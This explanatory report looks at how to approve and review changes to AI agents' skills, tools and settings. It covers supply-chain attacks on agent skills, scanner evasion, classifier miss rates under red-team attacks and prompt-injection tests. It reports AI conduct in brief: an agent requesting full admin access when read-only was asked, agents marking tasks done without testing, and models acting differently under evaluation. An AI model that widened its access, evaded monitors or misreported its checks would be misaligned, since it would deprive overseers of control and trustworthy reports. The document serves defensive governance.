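AIR wrote a skill and presented it as a way to build a brand's web page using Stitch, a Google design tool. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found no malicious line in the published file. The file's instructions were to follow the tool's online documentation and install whatever was missing, which would be sensible advice for any new software, but the web address belonged to AIR, not Google. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the link led to the genuine documentation at first. Once the skill was in wide use, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download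 and run a script.

The script sent each user's email address to AIR, which counted about 26,000 agents this way, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure, and AIR was about to launch its marketplace. AIR later wrote that it had "seized control" of these agents. That overstates what the script did, although a hostile script could have used the same access to read files or reach internal systems.

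Hoppe checked other parts of the story against public records on GitHub, including AIR's request to add the skill to a popular collection, the review of that request, and the file itself, which was still available in late September. The collection had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and the new skill appeared to have them too.

### How common malicious skills are

Surveys give a better idea of the scale of the problem than individual incidents do. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* covers 3,984 skills from major marketplaces in early 2026. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, analysed a registry of about 50,000 skills, a figure inferred from the percentages Unit 42 reports. It also cites the security company Bitdefender's count of early skills for OpenClaw, a personal agent that became popular at the start of the year. The largest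 sample is in a study that Trent summarises.

| Survey | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 confirmed malicious (1.9%), and 534 with a critical security issue (13.4%) |
| Unit 42 | About 50,000 | 2,490 with multi-stage attack chains (5.0%) |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks | About 17% with malicious payloads |
| Study summarised by Trent | Nearly 100,000 | 157 confirmed malicious (about 0.16%) |

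The highest rate is about a hundred times the lowest. The surveys cover different marketplaces and periods, and a skill with a suspicious chain of actions is not the same as one researchers have confirmed to be malicious. A single campaign can also change the rate, as in the largest sample, where one attacker accounted for more than half of the 157 malicious skills.

Other reports give counts without a rate. In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal announced in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days. By November, the security company Acronis had counted more than 575 (Pogorelec, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, 2026). VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills. A rate from that collection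 would be hard to apply to a marketplace, because people may be more likely to submit skills they already suspect.

Most of the problems seem to come from carelessness. Unit 42 traced 81.1% of the cases it classified to developers' oversights, such as errors in documentation, and 18.9% to hostile intent. In Snyk's survey, at most 76 of the 534 skills with critical issues, or 14%, were confirmed malicious. A carelessly written skill can still be dangerous, for example by exposing a password, but its author will usually be willing to fix it.

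### What scanners detect and what they miss

A conventional scanner searches a skill's files for known malware and suspicious code, but it misses much of what matters because a skill's instructions are in ordinary language. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), the technical report on Snyk's survey, argues that scanners have to analyse the code and the language together, and that asking a language model about the instructions is not enough.

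The scanners AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, examined only the submitted files, and all marked its skill as safe. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes attackers exploiting the same limitation in a campaign of more than 40 skills, which kept their malware on convincing fake websites where VirusTotal's scans would not find it. A scanner that followed links would catch some of these skills, but it would not have caught AIR's before the linked page changed.

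Attackers can also revise a skill until it passes. Three weeks before AIR published its test, the security firm Trail of Bits got past Cisco's scanner, all three scanners built into skills.sh, and the malicious-skill detector of ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. The Hacker News also cites research showing that scanners often give different results, partly because each checks a skill in isolation. They therefore can't detect dangers that arise only when a skill is combined with the agent's other tools.

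Zenity found the Paperclip clones by running skills in a controlled environment and watching what they did. This can reveal a program that the agent downloads only while working, provided the harmful content is in place during the test and the test triggers it. A test of the clones on 10 July, or on a machine where Paperclip was already running, might have found nothing.

### Pinning exact content

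Pinning works only if the harness verifies the files as well as recording which ones the reviewer approved. For a skill, the process would be:

1. A reviewer reads the skill and everything it loads, including secondary documents and dependencies.
2. A program outside the agent calculates a hash of each file and stores the hashes where the agent can't change them.
3. Just before the agent loads the skill, the harness calculates the hashes again from the files on disk.
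4. If any file is new, missing or different, the harness refuses to load the skill.

The third step would have caught the substituted code in Plugin4Shell. Pinning would also have protected a department that reviewed the Paperclip clones before 11 July and kept the copy it reviewed. However, a department that reviewed them on 12 July and missed the altered instructions would have pinned a copy containing the attack.

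Pinning doesn't cover web pages or code on a remote server, and it also delays fixes. The fixes for Plugin4Shell came in new versions of the agents, so a department that had pinned its agent's version would have kept the flaw until someone approved the update.

### Signing

A publisher signs a skill by hashing its files and using a private key to produce a signature from the hash. The harness checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed these exact files.

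Signing makes updates easier, because the department can approve a publisher's key once and accept every later version with a valid signature. But the department is then approving the publisher rather than each version. The person who cloned Paperclip could have signed the altered skills with their own valid key, and someone who stole a genuine publisher's key could sign anything in that publisher's name.

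The department could avoid this by adding its own signature after each review and having the harness load only files that carry it. Each signature would cover a single version and record who approved it. This would work even though Red Hat found no widely used scheme for signing skills.

### Asking again after every change

Cursor's remedy was to ask for approval again whenever an entry changed. This is simple and doesn't require judging whether a change is significant, but it can produce many prompts. Five typical MCP servers have had about 90 releases between them. If all 200 accounts agents asked separately about each release, their users would see about 18,000 prompts. One central decision for each release would reduce that to about 90 and give a reviewer more time to look at what had changed.

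Whether the prompt appears also depends on what the harness compares. Cursor compares the settings entry, so if the entry starts a program stored elsewhere, a change to that program may not trigger the prompt. A change to a web page, as in AIR's test, would not trigger it either.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends an approval after a set time, even if no one has noticed a change. This makes it useful for remote servers and web pages, which the department can't pin. If an approval lasts for *L* days and a harmful change is equally likely to occur at any point in that period, the change will last for *L*/2 days on average, assuming the reviewer notices it at the next review.

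A 30-day approval of the Paperclip clones granted on 5 July would have lasted until 4 August, two days after the skills were taken down. A seven-day approval granted the same day would have ended on 12 July, the day after the skills became harmful.

Approvals that expire sooner take more review time. If the accounts agent had 20 approved components and each review took half an hour, weekly renewal would take 520 hours a year and quarterly renewal would take 40. The department could set short approval periods for components that depend on outside material and longer ones for pinned files that refer to nothing else. Each renewal should include opening the links again, because repeating the same scan of unchanged files will probably give the same result.

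### Runtime attestation

Even after an approval has ended, an agent may keep its passwords and access keys. Runtime attestation addresses this by binding the agent's credentials to a digest of its configuration, a single hash calculated from all its parts. Many laptops do something similar when they start, with a security chip that releases the key to the disk only if the startup software matches an earlier measurement. For the accounts agent, it could work like this:

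1. The service that controls access to the ledger sends a random number to a measuring program outside the agent.
2. The measuring program hashes the harness, settings, standing instructions, tool definitions, skills and saved scripts, then combines the hashes into one digest.
3. It signs the digest and the random number with a key that the agent can't use. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old result.
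4. The service compares the digest with the configurations that reviewers have approved.
5. If it finds a match, it issues a credential that works for ten minutes. The agent has to repeat the process to get another.

If the agent edited its approval settings, the digest would change and the agent would lose access to the ledger within ten minutes, even if nobody noticed the edit. This works only if the digest includes the settings. Trent describes malware that alters coding agents' settings so that the malware runs at the start of each session. It can survive removal of the package that delivered it.

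A single digest also ties the approval to a combination of components, so the agent could not join two separately approved tools in a way that nobody had reviewed. The disadvantage is that the department would have to approve each combination it wanted to use, and ten components with two acceptable versions each can be combined in 1,024 ways. Even a harmless correction to one file would lock the agent out until someone approved the new digest.

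Ten minutes is also long enough to copy a ledger. Attackers have reason to go after the measuring program and its key, because anyone who controls them can make an altered agent look approved. The digest also has to leave out the agent's working notes and any code that runs on the vendor's servers.

Attestation would not have detected the change in AIR's test until the script altered something that the digest covered. Restricting what the agent could reach would have worked sooner. The accounts agent, as first approved, had no tool for opening web pages and no network access from Python, so it could not have fetched AIR's page or the script.

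## Who may approve a change

Pinning, signing and attestation enforce an existing approval, so they protect a badly judged change as well as a good one. The accounts department could leave approval to people, another AI model, or a program that checks mathematical proofs, but it shouldn't leave it to the agent requesting the change.

### Separating the proposer from the approver

Many regulations require segregation of duties. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from Google's DORA research programme on software teams, explains this as having someone other than the author approve each change, so that nobody controls the whole process alone. Gong and colleagues apply the same principle to agents that modify themselves. An agent may write a skill, test it and argue for it, but another party has to approve it. Passing a sandbox test gives that party evidence but doesn't by itself authorise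 the agent to use the skill.

Changes to the reviewer, the tests or the permissions need a stricter rule, because an agent that can alter its approver is separate from it in name only. Gong and colleagues would keep such changes under an authority that the proposed update can't modify or replace. A coding agent could then propose new skills, but could not rewrite the security tests used to check them or expand its own permissions.

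Suppose the accounts department requires a person's approval for any edit to the agent's settings, and the harness reads that requirement from the settings file. The agent's Python tool can write to the folder that holds the file, so one edit could delete both the requirement and the rule that a clerk must release payments. The department can prevent this by making an account that the agent can't use the owner of the file and giving the agent read-only access. The agent could still ask for a change, and the finance manager could make it.

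The clerk would be a poor choice to approve this edit, since the change would remove part of the clerk's work. The finance manager should read the changed line itself, because the agent would write any summary sent with the request.

The test entries with known answers, the program that hashes the scripts and the log of past approvals are easy to overlook, but they need the same protection as the settings. So do some of the agent's notes. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes that an agent may record what it learned during a session but may not write the rules for later sessions. A rule would change only after independent corroboration and a person's approval. Under this proposal, the accounts agent could note that a supplier's last ten invoices were correct, but not that the supplier's invoices no longer need checking. The distinction is hard to enforce because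 a model may infer the rule from the record.

### How well people approve changes

The traditional approver is a change advisory board or a senior manager. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), which surveyed people who build and run software, found that respondents whose organisations required such outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software. It also found no evidence that they had a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a problem someone has to fix.

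DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. Board members may also be too far from the work to understand what a change will do. A 2018 book by researchers from the same project called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

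The survey can't establish that much. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after something goes wrong, so some teams may have had a board because they were performing badly. Its measure of performance also includes speed, which a board reduces almost by design. A change fail rate counts only the problems that people notice, and a missing payment control might go unnoticed for months.

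DORA advises that someone other than the author still approve each change, but that the approver be closer to the work. A colleague reviews each change during development, automated tests catch common faults, and riskier changes get extra scrutiny. Explaining the approval process clearly also seems to help, since respondents with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers. In the accounts department, someone who handles invoices would be a better judge of the invoice skill than a company-wide board.

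People who approve an agent's actions one at a time often miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

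The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic was also justifying a decision to replace most prompts with an automated reviewer. Still, the decline over a session is a warning for the accounts department, whose clerk does similar work, releasing one payment after another.

People are more critical when they have something larger to judge. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before starting work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Users are evidently reading the plans, though they may often reject them because they want something different, not because they see a danger.

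### How much time review takes

Suppose each of the company's 200 accounts agents makes three lasting changes a day, and a person needs ten minutes to review one. Reviewing all 600 changes would take 100 hours a day, the full-time work of more than a dozen people. If an automatic check passed most changes and escalated 5% of them to a person, reviewing those 30 would take five hours a day.

Whether this is safe depends on which 30 changes reach the reviewer. Gholinejad's paper includes a simple model of what escapes review, meant for changes based on out-of-date information but usable for other faults. In simplified form, let *r* be the number of changes per day, *f* the share with a fault, *c* the number people can review, and *d* the chance that a reviewer catches a fault. If reviewers choose changes at random, the number of faulty changes that get through is:

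*rf*(1 − *d* × min(1, *c*/*r*))

Suppose 2% of the 600 changes are faulty, or 12 a day, and a reviewer catches 80% of the faults they look at. These figures are illustrative:

| Arrangement | Hours of review per day | Faulty changes that get through per day |
|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 100 | 2.4 |
| People review a random 5% | 5 | 11.5 |
| A check escalates 5%, including 90% of the faulty changes | 5 | 3.4 |
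| The same check, but reviewers catch only 13.6% of faults | 5 | 10.5 |

A good automatic check therefore lets one person do nearly as well as a large team, provided that person stays attentive. A catch rate like the one in Anthropic's experiment would remove most of the benefit. Escalating fewer changes should also help the reviewer stay attentive, although the model leaves this effect out because it treats the catch rate as fixed.

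### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a classifier, a model that checks the agent's tool calls and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If it blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Several tests have measured how often classifiers like this fail.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research then tried attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that in Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones.

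Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test with a much worse result. Across 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about permissions, the miss rate was 81%. Ambiguous cases are harder than clearly dangerous commands, so this isn't an estimate of the classifier's usual performance. But many of the risky actions were file edits that bypassed the classifier. Changing the accounts agent's approval settings is also a file edit, so the department would need to confirm that its automated reviewer examines such edits.

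| Test | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Actions beyond what the user wanted (Resilient Cyber) | 17% |
| Commands shown to paid testers (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, after strengthening (Anthropic) | 7% |
| Ambiguous permission requests (Machine Heart) | 81% |

Anthropic also commissioned a test of hidden instructions planted in material that agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but this is little evidence of the classifier's effect, because only 0.09% succeeded, on average, when the models ran without it. The test was more informative for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Its automated reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, stopping about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Both companies have since released newer models.

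These figures all concern single actions. A lasting change can be harder to judge. Saving a script, for example, is harmless in itself, but the script may do damage weeks later. But the classifier has blocked at least one excessive change in access. Someone at Anthropic had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

### Whether a reviewing model shares the author's blind spots

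If two reviewers each miss 11% of dangerous changes and their mistakes are independent, only about 1.2% get past both. If they miss the same changes, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. Gong and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may have the same biases, so a different model or prompt doesn't guarantee independence. A model may also behave differently when it expects an evaluation.

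Anthropic's experiment shows that people and a model can miss the same things. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of these, or 5%. Of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, the testers also refused 137, or 15%. The testers were therefore less useful where the classifier needed help, and combining the two would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six is a small number, but the result doesn't support the idea that a final human reviewer will catch what a model misses.

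Gong and colleagues recommend tests the agent has never seen, isolated test environments and restricted access to the evaluator. For the accounts agent's script, testing against past ledger entries with known answers would be a better second check than having another language model read the code, because the answers don't depend on any model's judgement.

Gholinejad also argues that a reviewing agent that reads only the change may approve something that contradicts a decision it hasn't seen. Comparing the change with recorded decisions lets the agent catch the contradiction, but only while the records are up to date.

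### Evidence that a check took place

Any reviewer also needs to know whether the agent tested its final version. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) divides a coding agent's work into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. It estimates that 23.4% of the episodes that changed code ended without any check after the last edit. The agent also marked 322 tasks as complete on its own to-do lists after editing files, and 57.8% of these had no check between the edit and the mark.

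The sample is 893 episodes from 45 sessions, all by one developer using GitHub Copilot. The developer was the paper's first author, who also audited the software that classified the episodes. The paper's range of 17.1% to 35.7% allows for classification errors but not for differences between developers or agents. The developer may have tested some of the code by hand, which wouldn't appear in the records. On the other hand, the software counted a check even if the code failed it. "About one in four" is therefore a fair description of this developer's sessions, but only weak evidence about agents in general.

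The test that Khan and Kumar K S used is still a good one for approvers. If an agent edits its script after testing it, the version used is not the version checked, as when a skill changes after review. The program that admits scripts should therefore run its own test on the exact file it is about to admit.

### Machine-checked proof

In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out how to accept code from a stranger without trusting the stranger or reading the code. Necula and Lee designed the method, proof-carrying code, for the kernel, the core of an operating system. It works as follows:

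1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may touch.
2. Whoever writes the program also supplies a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. A checking program on the receiving computer confirms that the proof is valid for this code and this policy.
4. If the proof is valid, the computer runs the code. Otherwise it refuses.

In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula emphasises that the check needs no signature or outside authority. This makes the method attractive for agents, because the same agent can write the code and the proof without approving its own work. The policy and the checker determine whether the code is accepted, and the agent must not be able to change either. The agent only has to prove that the code follows a stated rule, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove that a change is useful.

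Necula and Lee's main practical difficulty was producing the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models suit this work unusually well because their invented or mistaken steps do no harm. The checker rejects the proof, and the model tries again.

Large projects have since confirmed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The project built on fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes but can't try them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof covers every input up to 64 MB and establishes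 that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. No team of reviewers could read that much, and reviewers don't need to if the proof checker is sound.

The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, which is much less common than the x86 processors in most servers. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) began to address this limitation with a machine-checked proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86.

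### What a proof leaves out

A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that its answers are right. Even if the accounts agent proved that its reconciliation script always finishes and writes only to the results folder, the script could still treat dollars as pounds. Someone could add a rule about currencies to the policy, but only after thinking of the problem.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells such services, but another team's experience supports their claim. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the model never took shortcuts in its proofs. The problems included a mistake in the trusted base (the definitions and assumptions that the checker takes as given), which made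 a theorem weaker than the team intended. Succinct recommends writing the trusted base by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model. That recommendation follows from the stricter rule about controls, since an agent that writes the policy can make it easy to satisfy.

Much of an agent also can't be proved correct. The invoice skill's instructions are in ordinary English, so there is no formal statement of what they will lead the model to do. The department can't inspect the vendor's code behind "send message". The agent could also misuse a script that has been proved correct.

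An ordinary program is enough to check some important properties. For example, a few lines of code could read a proposed settings file and reject it unless every payment still requires a clerk's approval.

### When review gets switched off

A practical objection is that review slows agents down, so users get impatient and eventually someone turns it off. Anthropic's figures suggest this already happens. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and nearly half of command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything.

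Gholinejad considers this the most serious of five objections to governing capable agents, and accepts that once changes arrive quickly enough, people will skip any review that takes them minutes per change. Gholinejad proposes making the check on each change mechanical and reserving people's time for decisions, which are fewer and change less often. Routine changes would, in effect, be pre-approved.

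For the accounts department, the work might divide like this:

| Change | What a program checks | Who admits the change |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the reconciliation script | Results on unseen entries, and where the script writes | The program, within limits that people have approved |
| Invoice skill | Hash of each file, and accuracy on past invoices | A colleague who handles invoices and has read the instructions |
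| "Send message" tool | Whether its definition has changed since review | The person responsible for customers' data |
| Edit to the approval settings | Whether every payment still waits for a clerk | The finance manager, from an account the agent can't use |

Nobody has yet shown that this division stays workable as agents make more changes. Gholinejad built OSTEON, a plugin for Claude Code, along these lines and reports no measured effect. The plugin warns people when a source behind a recorded decision changes, and Gholinejad acknowledges that these warnings may multiply as changes increase, which would bring back the load on reviewers. OSTEON's own development history is also discouraging, since over 62 days Gholinejad recorded lessons from the work on only three days and never used the decision records.

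Automating the routine checks also makes it harder to notice when the remaining human review has become a formality. A reviewer who approves all 30 escalated changes every day may be seeing only good changes, or may have stopped reading them. The department could find out by occasionally including a harmless test change that the reviewer should reject, much as Anthropic's experiment did with its false prompts.

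## What AI companies and platforms require today

The accounts department can decide who may edit its agent's settings, but other companies supply the model and run the plugin directories, and they have their own rules about which changes need a new review. The model suppliers' rules cover only very large risks, and the directory operators check a tool without knowing what else a customer's agent can access. The department still has to judge whether its agent can safely have both the "send message" tool and access to the ledger.

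### Rules for model developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. The chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

Before releasing a model, a provider that has signed the Code writes a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. These risks include helping someone make a biological weapon and escaping human control. Under Measure 7.6, the provider has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances through "access to additional tools". Propensities are what a model tends to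 do, and affordances are features of its configuration and setting, such as the tools it can use and how closely people supervise it.

A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. If it learns of a problem some other way, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

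Measure 1.2 requires providers to run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, between full assessments. Each provider chooses the trigger points for these tests and may define them by time, computing power or affordances, among other things. A provider could therefore promise to repeat the tests whenever it gives a model a new type of tool, but the Code doesn't require this.

The provider also judges whether a change is material. It must give the updated report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, within five business days of confirming the update. Measure 7.2 limits the provider's discretion somewhat, because the original report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. In effect, the provider writes its own test of materiality before it knows which changes it will want to make.

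Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also test models for dangerous abilities under their own frameworks. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency. It also required a full assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities, which would include better harnesses.

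OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has no such timetable. It covers significant changes to a model's deployment, including major new features, if they mean that an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also tried to equip the models with suitable harnesses during tests, so that the results would cover systems that other people might later build.

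Testing on a timetable catches gradual improvements that nobody would call significant on any particular day, but a sudden improvement could go untested for months. OpenAI's rule is closer to the one in aviation, since it depends on whether the old evidence still applies. Under this rule, a sudden improvement can trigger new tests at once if somebody notices it. Sudden improvements can be large, as they were for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

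### What a model developer can see

The Code covers models, not the complete systems that customers build with them. A provider should consider the software that others may integrate its model into, but only as far as it can reasonably foresee this use. It must also keep a description of how the model fits into AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". A provider that runs its own agent must also monitor the model in that agent.

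A company that hosts a model can see some information about its customers' tools. When the accounts agent sends a request, it includes its tool definitions, so the provider receives the name and description of "send message", but not the vendor's code, the harness's approval settings or the rules on what the ledger credential can do. The reconciliation script may appear only as a call to run a Python file. If the department ran a downloaded model on its own computers, the provider would receive nothing.

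The provider therefore can't reassess its model each time a customer adds a tool. It can test the model with powerful tools before release, and the Code requires it to leave a safety margin for improvements in capability after the assessment and for people getting around safeguards. These measures may cover tools that resemble the ones tested, but they can't establish whether the accounts department's particular combination of mailbox, ledger and messaging tool is safe.

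### Rules for listed plugins and connectors

OpenAI once required a new review for almost any change to a published app's tools. *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the rule that tool names, signatures and descriptions were "locked for safety" after publication. In another thread, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a developer was reluctant to make small improvements because approval might take another 90 days.

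OpenAI has since moved to automated checks for most tool changes. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company scans each listed MCP server daily, and eligible updates go live once they pass. A new tool stays unavailable until it is approved. If a scan flags a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the previously approved definition, while other changes from the same server can go ahead. A developer who disagrees can appeal to OpenAI's review team. Changes to skills still require a new upload with its own checks and review.

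OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require a separate tool for each operation that the model can call, and forbid general-purpose tools that reach operations nobody has submitted for review. Otherwise, a developer could get around the review process by publishing a single tool called "run operation", then adding new operations behind it without changing the tool's definition. But when the scan holds an update, its findings concern the tool's metadata, so a developer who changed only the code behind an approved tool might still escape notice.

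Under Anthropic's current instructions, a developer can add, change or remove a tool simply by updating the server. An earlier version, *Manage your listing after publishing*, added that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up the new tools on its next connection. Anthropic's directory policy provides for "initial and ongoing reviews", so the company may review a server again, but a new tool doesn't by itself require it to.

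Anthropic is stricter about plugins, whose files it can inspect. Each new version goes through the same validation and security scan as the first submission. If a version fails or needs a reviewer's attention, the directory keeps offering the last published version.

| Change | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|
| A listed server adds a tool | The tool waits for approval | The developer can release it without resubmitting |
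| A listed server rewords a tool's description | Automated checks decide whether it goes live | The developer can release it without resubmitting |
| A developer edits a skill in a plugin | New upload, checks and review | Automatic scan, and sometimes a reviewer |

OpenAI's rule would give someone a chance to stop "send message" before the accounts agent could use it. But the tool would probably pass, because neither company's directory review covers the agent's other tools.

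### What administrators can control

Companies that use these products can set tighter rules for their own staff. OpenAI's rules are strictest for custom MCP servers, which customers connect without going through the public directory. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, an administrator approves a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs. If the developer changes them, an administrator has to fetch the new list, review it and publish the update. On the Enterprise plan, new actions start switched off, and the administrator can see how existing actions differ from their old versions.

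This comes close to pinning a tool's definition, although the server's code can still change. But OpenAI doesn't notify administrators when a server needs another review. They may find out only when a tool call fails because the live server no longer matches the snapshot. Someone in a hurry to restore the service may then approve the update without reading it closely.

For other apps that support the setting, administrators can decide in advance how to handle new actions. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists three options: enable every new action, enable only those that read data, or disable them all. Enabling only actions that read data would keep out "send message", but not a tool that reads strangers' web pages. Some apps don't offer the setting, so administrators can only allow or block the whole app.

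Users have less control than administrators. They can choose whether ChatGPT asks before using a connected app, but only within limits that administrators set. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* dates this control to June 2026. A user might therefore approve a single message without having had a say in whether the messaging tool should be available.

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner enables each connector, Anthropic's name for a link to an outside service. The owner can then set individual tools, or whole categories such as those that write or delete data, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Anthropic's instructions don't specify which setting applies to a tool that the server adds later. In the desktop version of Claude for Government, members can turn on or off any tool that the administrator hasn't listed, presumably including tools that appear after the list is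 made.

Enterprise customers can set further limits for different roles. For each tool, Claude applies the stricter of the role's limit and the organisation's. Anthropic notes that these settings don't cover connectors that members run on their own machines. It also warns that anyone who can manage roles can edit their own role to expand their access. An accounts clerk with that permission could both propose a change and approve it.

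Companies can also distribute plugins to their staff from a code repository. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* describes an automatic synchronisation, on by default, that can update the plugins when someone merges a change into the repository. Anthropic advises owners to review a plugin's hooks, which are programs that run at set points in the agent's work, before requiring the plugin. But a later synchronisation could bring in different hooks. The people with permission to merge changes into the repository therefore effectively approve the updates, so the owner should check who they are.

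GitHub leaves automatic updates for plugin marketplaces off unless an administrator turns them on. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support autoUpdate for plugin marketplaces* (2026) announced in August that companies could do this for individual marketplaces. Any marketplace on the company's list of permitted sources can qualify, so the company approves the publisher rather than each version.

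### Microsoft's approvals for agents and servers

Microsoft separates approval of an agent from approval of its permissions. When a developer publishes a new version of an agent, Microsoft marks it as "Update pending" in the administrator's list, and staff keep using the old version until someone approves the new one. According to Microsoft's *AI Admin role has permissions to manage Copilot agents*, an AI administrator can accept or reject the update, but only a more senior administrator can consent to permissions.

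MCP servers need their own approval in Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. Each server is a permission that an administrator must grant before an agent can use it. A separate Microsoft guide recommends deciding whether each agent may use each server. The accounts department could then refuse a server that is safe for another team. But an Agent 365 permission covers the whole server, so it may also cover tools the vendor adds later.

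Microsoft has also relaxed its rule on changes to tools. According to StackOne, which sells software for connecting agents to services, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot previously had a fixed list of tools by default, and a developer had to republish the agent and have it validated again before it could use a server's new tools. itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, announced that these tools could update while an agent was running, without republication. Microsoft planned to finish the rollout by July 2026.

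OpenAI's directory and Microsoft have therefore moved away from reviewing the whole product after each change. This is reasonable because a slow review also delays repairs, and small improvements may not be worth a long wait. OpenAI still checks the new definitions before they go live. Dynamic discovery removes the check that used to accompany republication, so administrators themselves have to inspect the tools and audit records for changes.

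### The browser-extension comparison

Chrome has dealt with a similar problem for years with browser extensions, which update automatically. Each extension declares the permissions it needs, such as reading the pages a user visits. If an update requests a permission that requires a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. An update that needs no additional permissions installs without the user's approval.

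This significance test is simple because the browser only compares two lists of permissions. Applied to the accounts agent, it would stop the vendor's server from adding "send message" until somebody agreed. It would let through a new version of the invoice skill, because the skill uses access the agent already has.

The rule's main weakness is that a harmful update often needs no new permission. In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into giving them access to its Chrome extension, which had about 400,000 users. They published a version that stole login data. The extension could already read that data, so the update needed no new permission and spread through normal automatic updates.

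People also tend to ignore permission requests. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed an app. In an online survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The study concerned new apps on old phones, so it doesn't measure what happens when Chrome disables an extension that someone relies on. If anything, that user has more reason to click "accept" without reading.

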